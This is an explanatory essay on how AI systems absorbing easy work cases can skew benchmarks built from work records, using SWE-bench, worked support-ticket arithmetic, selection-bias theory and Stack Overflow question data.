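# How AI adoption changes the real-work tasks later used to evaluate AI

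## What are benchmarks built from work records, and how could AI use bias them?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines one as a pairing of one or more datasets with an evaluation metric: in practice, a set of tasks and a rule that turns a system's answers into a score. Some builders write the tasks themselves. Others take them from work records, the traces that real work leaves behind, such as support tickets, logged coding sessions and pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which someone reviews before merging it.)

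AI systems now do part of the work that produces these records. If they handle some kinds of cases more often than others, the remaining records contain a different mix of cases than before. A benchmark built from those records may then mismeasure both how good a new model is and how much of the work AI can already do. Few people have studied this effect on benchmark scores directly, so most of the argument relies on evidence about the individual steps.

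### How a bug report becomes a test

Django is a free toolkit for building websites in Python. It checks new usernames against a pattern meant to allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a ticket on Django's public bug tracker, Grosse pointed out that the pattern also accepted names ending in a line break. This happened because the symbol `$`, which programmers use to mark the end of a text, also matches just before a final line break in Python. Grosse proposed new symbols for both ends of the pattern and called the change trivial. Another contributor, Ryan Schave, took the ticket. A reviewer complained that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name, but it turned out that the old start symbol already handled that case. The final fix therefore changed only the end symbol, to `\Z`, and the ticket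 was closed as fixed.

That ticket later became an item in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that researchers at Princeton and Chicago released in 2023. To make an item, the builders restore the codebase to its state just before the fix. The model receives the old code and the text of the bug report, but not the tests or the human fix, which serves as the reference solution. A program then applies the model's change and runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and those that passed both times and should still pass. The model gets credit only if all of them pass. Its code can differ from the human fix as long as it produces the same result. Grosse's original two-symbol version should also pass, since it accepts and rejects the same names.

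Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in bulk for *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, keeping only cases that installed and ran properly and in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, roughly one pull request in forty. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

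The selection process keeps only one in forty candidates, and it favours certain kinds of work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examines the best-known subset of SWE-bench, 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after software developers had screened out unclear or unfair ones. The screeners judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Brand and Denain attribute the short times to the selection procedure, because requiring a merged pull request with new tests favours small, isolated bugs, and the human screening then removes issues whose scope is vague.

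The older benchmarks were never a fair sample of programming work, because they leaned towards easy cases from the start. But the builders wrote their filters down, and the published list of 500 tasks stayed the same from one model to the next. Testers often skip a few tasks that will not run reliably on their machines. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of test results from the research group Epoch AI, leaves out 16. AI use would add another filter that no builder chose and that can shift whenever a better model comes out.

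### Why builders want recent records

Benchmarks built from work records are appealing because they are realistic. Earlier coding tests such as HumanEval consisted mostly of self-contained puzzles with solutions a few lines long. In SWE-bench, the codebases average 438,000 lines, and the model has to find the few relevant ones. The tasks come from bug reports filed by people who wanted the bugs fixed and weren't trying to write a test.

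Work records also supply new tasks, which is useful because developers train models on huge quantities of public code. A task older than the model may have been in the training data together with its answer, but a task that arose after training cannot have been. Jimenez and colleagues presented it as a strength of their method that anyone could rerun the collection to get new tasks. SWE-bench nevertheless stayed a frozen benchmark, meaning that its tasks remain the same over time, and Brand and Denain found that half of the issues in its Verified subset dated from 2020 or earlier. Others created refreshed benchmarks, in which the builders regularly replace or add tasks. Two of these, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, were still receiving new tasks in the autumn of 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code.

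What happened to SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of tasks, shows why benchmark builders want new material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had curated itself. One reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the answers in training. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. One of these tasks was the username bug. Given only the task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash returned the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change.

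The other reason was faulty tests, which produce grades that don't match the quality of the work. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a helper function by a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The defective tasks found in this review alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was invalid.

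*SWE-bench Verified* is also saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the ceiling that the remaining differences tell little. Vals AI, a testing company, lists a top score of 97.00% for September 2026, by Claude Opus 5, and no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

SWE-Bench Pro, its designated successor, has fared only somewhat better. It uses longer tasks, also from the histories of real projects. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken. OpenAI attributed much of the problem to the source material, because people write issues and pull requests to work with one another, often over long exchanges, and their tests check one particular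 change. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its conclusion without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check it.

In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) published a repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the public tasks, and that the project repaired or removed 480 of the 731, leaving 642. The best system solves 99.4% of the remaining tasks, so the benchmark was already saturated at the top when it was released, though it still separates weaker systems. On a hard subset of 51 tasks, the tested systems score between 52.9% and 98.0%. The repair did not change the age of the tasks, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models tested.

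Some benchmark builders have stopped taking tasks from finished work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) instead uses 100 new tasks written by experts, 76 of them private. The coding company Cognition has made its tasks larger. The reference solutions in its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) touch 67% more files on average than those in the previous version, and the leading model scores 45.5%. But real work records remain cheap and plentiful, and refreshed benchmarks depend on them. Companies also build private tests from their own engineers' pull requests and coding sessions.

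### How AI use could change the sample

Using new records avoids old answers, but these records come from workplaces where AI already handles some of the work. Suppose the username bug arrived today. It would be part of the project's intake, which is all the cases that arrive in a period, regardless of who or what handles them. Somebody would decide, by rule or habit, whether to give it to an AI system or a person. This decision is called routing. Cases that the AI system completes without a person doing the work are called absorbed cases, and those left for people are called residual cases.

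The Django ticket for this bug has "yes" in the "Easy pickings" field. Such bugs seem like likely candidates for absorption. GitHub suggests that users of its Copilot coding agent start it on simpler tasks, such as fixing bugs or updating documentation, and lists broad, complex or ambiguous issues among those that developers may prefer to handle themselves.

If many teams work this way, the case mix of the residual cases changes, meaning the proportions of easy, medium and hard cases, or of different kinds of case. Hard cases would make up a larger share of the residue even if the intake had not changed. A benchmark sampled from the residue is therefore harder, and a new model scores lower on it than it would on the intake. Someone who compares that score with last year's may conclude that progress has slowed. Someone else may cite it as proof that AI cannot yet do the job, although the cases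 that AI does every day could not enter the sample. Statisticians call this selection bias, because the chance of being sampled depends on the thing being measured, here whether an AI system can handle the case.

Each step in this argument could be wrong. GitHub's advice shows only what the company recommends, which is weaker evidence than a count of the tasks teams actually give to agents. Difficulty also isn't the only factor in deciding who gets a task. GitHub includes security and authentication among the matters that people may want to handle themselves, and the username bug is in Django's authentication code. A team might therefore keep the bug for a person even though it is easy enough for an agent. If a project followed the advice closely, the tasks left for people could be a mix of hard ones and trivial but sensitive ones.

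A case that AI handles doesn't always disappear from the record. Copilot's agent, for example, opens a pull request that goes through the same review as a human one. The case can stay in the record with the AI-written change as its reference solution, unless the benchmark's builder excludes AI-written work. But a question that a chatbot answers before anyone files a ticket may leave no record. The outcome depends on the workplace and the builder's filters.

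A set of tasks from last week, with answers that no model has seen, flawless grading and plenty of room for higher scores, could still have a case mix far from that of the intake. If that shift makes the new tasks harder, the low scores can be mistaken for relief from saturation. They can also be mistaken for evidence of contamination in the old tasks, because a model that has memorised answers should do worse on new material. Jimenez and colleagues compared old and new tasks in this way in 2023, giving each model the files that the human fix had changed. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, and they took the small gap as reassuring. On records from 2026, a large gap could mean that the model had memorised the old answers, or that the new tasks are harder because AI had already done the easy ones.

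### Bainbridge's leftover tasks

The idea that automation leaves people with an odd set of leftover tasks is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. She described designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system, but still leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The result may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought for how anyone will do them.

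"Arbitrary" describes the coding tasks left to people better than "hard" does. Which tasks remain depends on what the designer managed to automate and, with AI, also on what people are willing to hand over, so the remaining tasks are not necessarily the hardest.

Bainbridge also argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching an automatic system may have lost the skill needed to take over. Operators who step in suddenly also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Those who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

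Bainbridge's second point concerns how hard a given case is for the person who gets it, which is separate from selection's effect on which cases remain. If the point carries over to programming, the same bug might take a person longer to fix in 2026 than in 2019, which would matter for any benchmark that measures difficulty by human working time. This is an extrapolation, because the paper concerns plant operators and has no data on how the mix of their tasks changed. The designers Bainbridge describes also largely settled the division of labour when they built the plant, whereas a software team can change which tasks it gives to AI the week a new model comes out. The tasks left to people in one quarter may therefore not resemble those left in the next.

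## How does removing the easy cases change a benchmark score?

A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on the case mix as well as on the model. If the cases fall into difficulty bands, the score is each band's share of the test times the model's success rate in that band, summed over the bands:

score = (easy share × easy success rate) + (medium share × medium success rate) + (hard share × hard success rate)

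A model's score can therefore drop even though the model hasn't become worse at anything. This happens whenever the test loses cases from a difficulty range where the model does well.

### A thousand tickets

Suppose a support desk receives 1,000 tickets in a month, with 500 easy, 300 medium and 200 hard. (The numbers are invented.) Model A resolves 90% of the easy tickets, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones. In total it resolves 450 + 150 + 20 = 620 tickets, a score of 62% on the intake. The company tries A on every ticket and passes the unresolved ones to people, who get 50 easy, 150 medium and 180 hard tickets, 380 in all. Hard tickets are 20% of the intake but 47% of what people handle.

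A later model, B, resolves 95% of easy tickets, 70% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones, so it is better than A in every band. On the intake it would resolve 475 + 210 + 60 = 745 tickets, or 74.5%. If someone builds the new benchmark from the 380 tickets that people handled, B's score on it depends on how many of the tickets B can resolve are ones A already resolved. That number can't be calculated from the success rates alone.

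If the two models' successes are independent within each band, B is as likely to resolve a ticket that A failed as any other ticket in that band. B then resolves its usual 95%, 70% and 30% of the easy, medium and hard leftovers, for an expected total of 206.5 out of 380 tickets, or 54%. If B instead resolves everything A resolved, plus more, the only leftovers it resolves are its gains over A, which are 475 − 450 = 25 easy tickets, 210 − 150 = 60 medium ones and 60 − 20 = 40 hard ones. That is 125 out of 380, or 33%.

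| Band | Intake | A resolves | Left for people | B resolves of these, if independent | B resolves of these, if B solves all that A did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 50 | 47.5 | 25 |
| Medium | 300 | 150 | 150 | 105 | 60 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 180 | 54 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 380 | 206.5 (54%) | 125 (33%) |

Anyone comparing published scores would see 62% for A, from a benchmark built before the company used AI, and 54% or 33% for B, so B would look worse even though it is the better model.

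The drop from 74.5% to 54% comes entirely from the change in case mix. The further drop to 33% happens within the bands. "Medium" covers tickets of varying difficulty, and A has already resolved the ones that suit models, so B resolves only 40% of the remaining medium tickets instead of 70%. Restoring the bands' original weights would not reverse this second drop. Two models with similar training probably fail on many of the same tickets, which would put B closer to 33%. A model with very different strengths from A's could score above 54%. But even if B resolved as many of A's failures as its success rates allow, it would resolve 260 of the 380, or 68%, which is still below its true 74.5%.

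### Sampling from what the AI handled

A benchmark builder could also draw on the 620 tickets that A absorbed, of which 450 are easy, 150 medium and 20 hard. If B's successes are independent of A's, B is expected to resolve 538.5 of them, or 87%. If B resolves everything A did, it scores 100%. So a builder who samples the same month's work at the same company could report anything from 33% to 100% for B, depending on the overlap and on which tickets went into the test. Residual cases understate B's ability here and absorbed cases overstate it. The intake score is the average of the two scores, weighted by the number of tickets in each group, so the two errors offset each other.

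The same relation holds without any difficulty bands:

residual score = intake score − C ÷ (share of cases left for people)

absorbed score = intake score + C ÷ (share of cases absorbed)

C is the covariance between whether the old AI system absorbed a case and whether the new model can solve it. It is positive if the new model does better on absorbed cases than on the rest, zero if it does equally well on both, and negative if it does better on the rest. In the example, C is about 0.077 if A's and B's successes are independent and 0.158 if B resolves everything A did. Because C is divided by the share of cases left for people, the same covariance distorts the residual score more as AI takes over more of the work.

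Usage data from AI companies cover the tasks that people give to AI. Anthropic (2026) compared its logs with results from METR, a research organisation that gives models a fixed set of tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR's figure was 2 hours. The figure was about 3.5 hours in Anthropic's records of business use through its programming interface, and about 19 hours in conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to selection, since users bring tasks they are more confident will work.

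The gap is in the expected direction, but it is unknown how much of it comes from selection. Some of it may come from users breaking long tasks into steps and correcting mistakes during a conversation. The 19 hours is extrapolated from a fitted line, and Claude judged both whether each conversation succeeded and how long a person would have needed. The logs also include failures, so they cover every kind of case users gave to AI, not only the absorbed cases in the ticket example.

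### When the argument fails

If C is zero, there is no bias. The simplest way to achieve this would be to route cases at random, but that isn't enough if people also pick up the AI's failures. Suppose the company sends a random half of its tickets to A and the other half straight to people. A resolves 310 of its 500 and hands back 190, so people end up with 690. B resolves 69% of these 690 with independent successes, or 63% if it resolves everything A did, but its true rate is 74.5%. Only the 500 tickets that went straight to people are a fair sample, so a benchmark builder would need to know which ones they were.

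The case mix also stops mattering if the new model does equally well in every band. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that project maintainers merged agents' pull requests more often for structured, less challenging work, such as managing build scripts, than for implementing functions. The differences between kinds of task mostly disappeared in the last of the study's four stages of a project's history. Removing the easy cases might therefore change the score less on a benchmark drawn from mature projects than on one drawn from young projects, although merges also depend on what agents were asked to do and how strict the reviewers were.

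#### Easy for whom?

The example ranks tasks by difficulty in the same order for people and models, but in practice the two orders may differ. Anthropic estimated that the tasks in its Claude.ai data require an average of 14.4 years of schooling, compared with 13.2 years for tasks across the economy. Removing the tasks AI covers would therefore leave less-skilled work on average. A travel agent, for example, would lose itinerary planning and keep ticket printing and payment collection, though a property manager would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations.

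Years of schooling are a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model, so this case may not be the reverse of the ticket example that it appears to be. Printing a ticket takes little education, yet a chatbot without a printer can't do it. If the remaining tasks are simple for people but hard for models, the benchmark still understates the new model's ability. Someone who judged the tasks by how hard they are for people would see no sign of a shift, or would conclude that the test had become easier. In Anthropic's data, success fell only slightly with schooling, from 70% for tasks below high-school level to 66% for college-level ones.

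The two scales seem to agree in one case from radiology. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that an AI system used in German breast-cancer screening tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read every examination, spending an average of 39 seconds on those tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. If the AI had handled the normal ones alone, radiologists would have been left with the examinations that took longer on average. Some of the gap may come from the tag itself, because a "normal" label could encourage a quicker look and the study measured reading times only in the AI group. Reading time also isn't the same as difficulty. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which discusses letting AI sign off scans in the United Kingdom, predicts that radiologists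 will be left with more complex cases. But it also notes that some consider confidently calling an image normal harder than spotting disease.

#### Risk, law and customers' wishes

A company may also route cases by something other than what the AI can do. The law may reserve a decision for a person, or a team may have people handle anything that touches security, as with the username bug. Customers may also prefer a person. In a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*), 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI for support also offer a way to reach a human agent. If people with simple questions use that option as often as people with complicated ones, many easy tickets stay in the human record and the bias shrinks.

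Survey respondents answered a question about having the option of a human agent, which is weak evidence of who uses it. A customer with a forgotten password may want an agent to be available but still use the chatbot's reset link, while someone with a disputed bill may ask for a person straight away. If so, customers with harder problems would be more likely to choose a person after all.

#### People who keep the easy work

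The bias can even reverse if people reserve easy cases for themselves. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, forbids the use of AI on issues labelled "good first issue". It says these issues are rarely urgent and exist so that newcomers can learn the codebase. Suppose the support desk similarly kept all 500 easy tickets for people. A would get only the medium and hard tickets and would resolve 170 of them, leaving people with 500 easy, 150 medium and 180 hard tickets. If B's successes are independent of A's, B resolves 76% of these 830 tickets, slightly more than its 74.5% on the intake, because easy tickets now make up a larger share. But if B can resolve every ticket that A did, it scores 69%, which is below its intake score, because A has removed the more tractable medium and hard tickets.

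A rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it, and other evidence suggests that they readily hand easy work to AI. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, quote someone on a mailing list for open-source mentors complaining of a flood of pull requests "for simple tasks that were clearly generated by an LLM". Many such pull requests are rejected, though, which leaves the tasks undone. Afroz and colleagues estimate that, across 294 projects, one-time contributors' merge rates in 2025 were 18% below what earlier trends predicted.

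*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could do each of 24 simple tasks alone or with a chatbot. They used the chatbot more often than a separate group's stated preferences had suggested. People also overestimated how much it helped. This gives reason to doubt that workers will generally keep easy tasks for themselves. It also shows that people sometimes hand work over even when doing so doesn't benefit them.

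Some evidence suggests that people choose tasks that suit the AI in ordinary use. *Working with AI* (2025) infers from conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that users have discovered the information tasks where AI can help most broadly. If that also holds for support desks and software teams, C would usually be positive. None of these studies measured C, which would require running a new model on both the absorbed and the residual cases from one workplace.

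### How a series of new benchmarks can stay flat

The ticket example covers one change of model. A refreshed benchmark repeats the process. Suppose that the company replaces A with B, and later B with C, D and E, that each model resolves everything its predecessor did, and that the builder always draws the new test from the tickets its predecessor left for people. A model's score on that test is then the fraction of its predecessor's failures that it fixes:

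score on the new benchmark = (new model's intake score − old model's intake score) ÷ (100% − old model's intake score)

For B, this gives 12.5 ÷ 38, which is the 33% from before. If each later model also fixes about a third of what its predecessor left unfixed, the results are as follows.

| Model | Score on the whole intake | Score on the refreshed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 62% (no AI in use yet) |
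| B | 74.5% | 33% |
| C | 82.9% | 33% |
| D | 88.5% | 33% |
| E | 92.3% | 33% |

The scores in the right-hand column drop sharply and then barely change, even though the share of tickets that still need a person falls from 38% to under 8%. A refreshed score can even fall while ability rises. If C had reached 80% instead of 82.9%, for example, its benchmark score would have been 22%. The refreshed score is useful as a measure of how large the latest improvement was relative to the work that remained, but not as a measure of the level of ability.

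Anthropic warns of a related problem in its own usage data. Its chart of success against task length may not show any improvement when models get better, because users may bring harder versions of similar tasks to a new model. In the table, the remaining tasks are harder because the old model has removed the easy cases, not because users chose harder ones.

Some researchers have deliberately built benchmarks from models' failures. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write examples over three rounds to fool a current model at natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Examples that the model got right went into the training data. The test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and that people had confirmed were correctly labelled. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*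 (2021) criticises the related practice of filtering an existing pool of examples down to a model's failures, because this can remove every test of a skill that the task requires but the model has already mastered. Routine AI use could remove such tests from work records in the same way.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed such designs mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In their basic setup, developers fit a model to the current data, annotators find the cases it gets wrong, and the next round's data combine those cases with the earlier data. They prove that models improve at first but that progress can stall after three rounds, because later models may lose what earlier ones had learned. This stall appears when the models are measured on the full, unchanged range of cases, whereas the line in the table is flat even though each model does better on the intake than the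 last. The proof also assumes that developers train the models on the benchmark's own data, which the ticket example doesn't.

Another of their results carries over more easily. When some labels are wrong, removing the easy cases raises the share of mislabelled ones, because even a good model keeps "failing" them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 tickets have faulty tests that no correct answer can pass. They make up 2% of the intake, 5% of what A leaves and 26% of what E leaves. A benchmark drawn from the tickets E leaves would cap every model's score at 74%.

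OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. The audit found many defective tests, but it covered only tasks that a model often failed and didn't compare them with tasks that models usually solved. Still, tests that reject correct solutions are likely to be more common among the tasks that models fail.

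### What existing theory covers

Performative prediction, a field that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, is the broadest theory of feedback between models and their data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic forecast. If a service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. The theory describes such effects with a distribution map, D, which assigns to each model the data that would arise from deploying it. In the ticket example, D(A) could be the tickets left over once A is in use. A benchmark built from those leftovers measures B's error on D(A), which is 46% or 67%, compared with 25.5% on the intake.

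Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state that data collected while one model is in use generally don't show how another would perform once deployed. They add that a model can get better results either by learning to predict the existing data better or by steering the data towards cases that are easier to predict. A support bot steers the data when it hands more of its difficult tickets to people, which raises its success rate on the tickets it keeps without making it more capable.

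Research in this field mostly addresses a different question, however. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes its aim as finding algorithms that produce models that work well on the data those models bring about. That aim makes little sense for leftover tickets, because every model scores zero on the tickets it has just failed. And while drivers in the traffic example actually take another road, the same 1,000 tickets arrive whichever model the company uses. The choice of model changes only which tickets reach the benchmark, so the intake remains the right standard for judging B.

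The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. A workplace may take months to trust a new model, so the tasks left over in its first week could differ a lot from those left over six months later. A more recent paper, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), develops ways to calculate valid margins of error for estimates when the model in use shapes the data. It also discusses language models that help generate their own training data, but it doesn't deal with benchmarks that lose the cases an earlier model solved.

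Medicine has a related problem that researchers call being a "victim of its own success". *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors act on the warning and the blood pressure never drops, so the model seems to have exaggerated the risk and gets a worse evaluation because doctors used it. The patient stays in the data with a changed outcome, though, whereas a ticket that AI handles may drop out of the sample altogether.

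The statistical literature on selective labels comes closer to the problem of missing cases. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that selective labels arise when an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. In medicine, where researchers have studied the problem since at least 1983, it is called verification bias. If only some patients get the definitive test, a study of those patients can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is. A hospital usually still has records of the patients who didn't get the definitive test, but a support desk may have nothing from a customer whose question the chatbot answered.

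*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which the observed cases are enough. Among cases with the same recorded features, selection must be as good as random, and cases of every kind must have a real chance of being observed. The ticket example meets both conditions if the models' successes are independent within each band. If B resolves everything A did, the example fails the first condition, because A has sorted the medium tickets by something that the label "medium" doesn't capture. If a later model resolved every easy ticket, the example would fail the second condition too, because no easy tickets would be left to estimate from.

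## Do the easy cases really leave the record?

The ticket example depends on the assumption that AI takes mostly easy cases and leaves the harder ones to people. Checking this against real work requires records from before and after AI arrived, with enough detail to judge how hard each case was. Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask one another for help, fits well. Its archive goes back to 2008, and its users have had an obvious alternative since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot has little reason to post the question, so the site's newer questions are largely residual cases.

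### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site from two years before the release to three years after it. They sampled 30 questions a day about the programming language Python, 54,600 in all, and had a language model grade each one as basic, intermediate or advanced. Four trained annotators had graded 324 questions with a published rubric, and the team checked the model against questions on which all four agreed.

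Before the release, basic questions averaged 33.5% of the total and intermediate ones 53.3%. Three years later, basic questions had fallen to 6.7% and intermediate ones to 35.1%, while advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%.

If model B from the ticket example kept its invented success rates of 95%, 70% and 30%, it would score about 73% on the old mix and 49% on the new one. This illustrates how much a shift of this size could change a benchmark score, but nobody has graded a real model on both mixes.

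Han and colleagues also measured the cyclomatic complexity of the code that people pasted into their questions. This measure counts the decision points in a program, such as branches and loops. In the Python questions, complexity was stable for a year before the release and then began to rise. Across the 13 languages with enough code to analyse, it ended up about 4.9% above the level that the earlier trend predicted.

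That increase is small compared with the more than threefold rise in the share of advanced questions. This may be partly because the measure misses much of what makes a question hard. For example, a question about a badly configured database can be very difficult and contain no loops. The complexity figures are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

### How many hard questions left too?

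The share of advanced questions can grow without people posting more of them. Han and colleagues estimate that, across 30 languages, the number of questions had fallen to about 80% below its earlier trend by the end of the study. Combining this estimate with the shares gives a rough idea of how the number of each kind of question changed. Suppose the earlier trend would have produced 100 questions in a given period, but people posted only 20.

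| Difficulty | Expected on the old trend | Left after an 80% fall | Change | Change if the total fell by 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5 | 1.3 | −96% | −99% |
| Intermediate | 53.3 | 7.0 | −87% | −98% |
| Advanced | 15 | 10.8 | −28% | −87% |

On this calculation, basic questions almost vanished, while advanced ones fell by about a quarter. The numbers are rough because the shares cover only Python, whose question count fell more than those of rarer languages such as Prolog and Fortran. The starting shares also add up to 102%, probably because the 15% for advanced questions comes from a single point in time and the other two are averages. If advanced questions instead started at 13%, the remainder after those averages, they fell by less than a fifth.

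The choice of baseline matters much more. Stack Overflow was already losing questions before ChatGPT, and the 80% excludes the losses expected from that earlier trend. The raw count fell further, by 96%, from about 100,000 questions a month at the start of 2023 to 3,607 in December 2025, according to Futurism's *Stack Underflow*. (Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 for the same December, 78% below the year before.) The last column of the table uses the 96% figure, which implies that most of the advanced questions disappeared too.

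Whatever the total fall in volume was, the shares imply that an advanced question was about 18 times as likely as a basic one to still turn up on the site. Both kinds of question declined, but basic ones declined much faster.

Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar questions were less affected at first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li on 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Sharma and Li called a question novel if users had never combined its subject tags before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions with familiar combinations fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. A new combination of tags isn't necessarily difficult, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Still, it's plausible that the chatbots of early 2023 drew mainly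 routine questions away from Stack Overflow and that later models drew away many of the difficult ones too.

If the Python shares hold for the whole site, someone building a benchmark from December 2025 questions would have had roughly 240 basic ones to choose from, compared with about 33,000 a month at the start of 2023.

### Popular subjects lost more

Besides difficulty for people, Han and colleagues looked at how much training data AI had on a subject. They also expected AI to take over subjects with plenty of training data, and they used the number of earlier Stack Overflow questions as a stand-in for the amount. The amount of training data is closer to a measure of what is easy for a model.

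Software sorted the Python questions into 50 topics. The ten most common topics before ChatGPT, which included loops and basic web scraping, began with about 35% of all questions and lost share. The ten rarest, which included testing tools and less common databases, began with about 8% and gained share. Languages that already had more questions also tended to lose more new ones. An early study of the site, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), had already found larger losses in the most widely used programming languages.

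Han and colleagues' numbers don't establish their further conclusion that the loss of easy questions happened almost entirely in data-rich subjects. The trend in the basic share became steeper by 0.13 percentage points a week for questions with common tags and by nearly as much, 0.11 points, for questions with rare tags. Only the first change was statistically significant. But rare tags accounted for only about 0.2% of all tag use, so the second estimate probably rests on very few questions, and a real decline there would be hard to detect.

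Some of the change also comes from new subjects. The share of questions tagged with OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% to 0.15%, and people couldn't have asked most of those questions in 2020. This tag is far too small to explain the overall shift, but programmers now work with many tools that didn't exist before. Those tools would bring new and possibly harder questions even if no chatbot had answered the old ones.

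### Other explanations

The mix of people asking questions may have changed. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) classified users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT and followed them for a year afterwards. Users who had mostly asked questions asked somewhat fewer, while those who had mostly answered them asked as many as before. The answerers' questions were also more often about new subjects. After the release, 3.3% of them carried a tag that hadn't existed earlier, compared with 1.9% of the habitual askers' questions.

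So the mix probably shifted in part because experienced users now make up more of the people asking. A benchmark loses the easy questions whether beginners send only those to a chatbot or abandon the site for it completely. But if beginners left for some other reason, AI wouldn't have absorbed their questions, and we could infer little about what it can do from the missing cases. Kim and colleagues can't settle why beginners left, because they excluded everyone who joined after the release. Their averages are above one question per user per week, which suggests that they count only people who posted that week and so miss those who stopped asking.

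Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written content is also a poor explanation for programming questions getting harder. The ban began on December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) studied such bans across Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. It found that questions became longer and more subjective after a ban only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

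The site also had problems well before ChatGPT. It had a reputation for being unwelcoming to newcomers, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of its decline to around 2014. Such a slow decline doesn't easily explain a change in trend around the end of 2022. Han and colleagues also repeated their topic analysis for 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift. But they describe that check only for topics, so it doesn't rule out an older trend towards harder questions.

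#### Mistakes by the AI grader

All four annotators agreed on only 124 of the 324 questions, and Han and colleagues tested their grading model on those. These are probably the clearest questions, so the model's accuracy on the other 200, and on the many like them in the full sample, is unknown.

Random mistakes would only blur the trend, but a mistake that becomes more common over time could create one. For example, a model might rate questions as difficult because they are long or involve unfamiliar software, and both kinds are more common among recent questions. Han and colleagues got similar results with a second language model, which is some evidence against this, though both models could make the same mistake.

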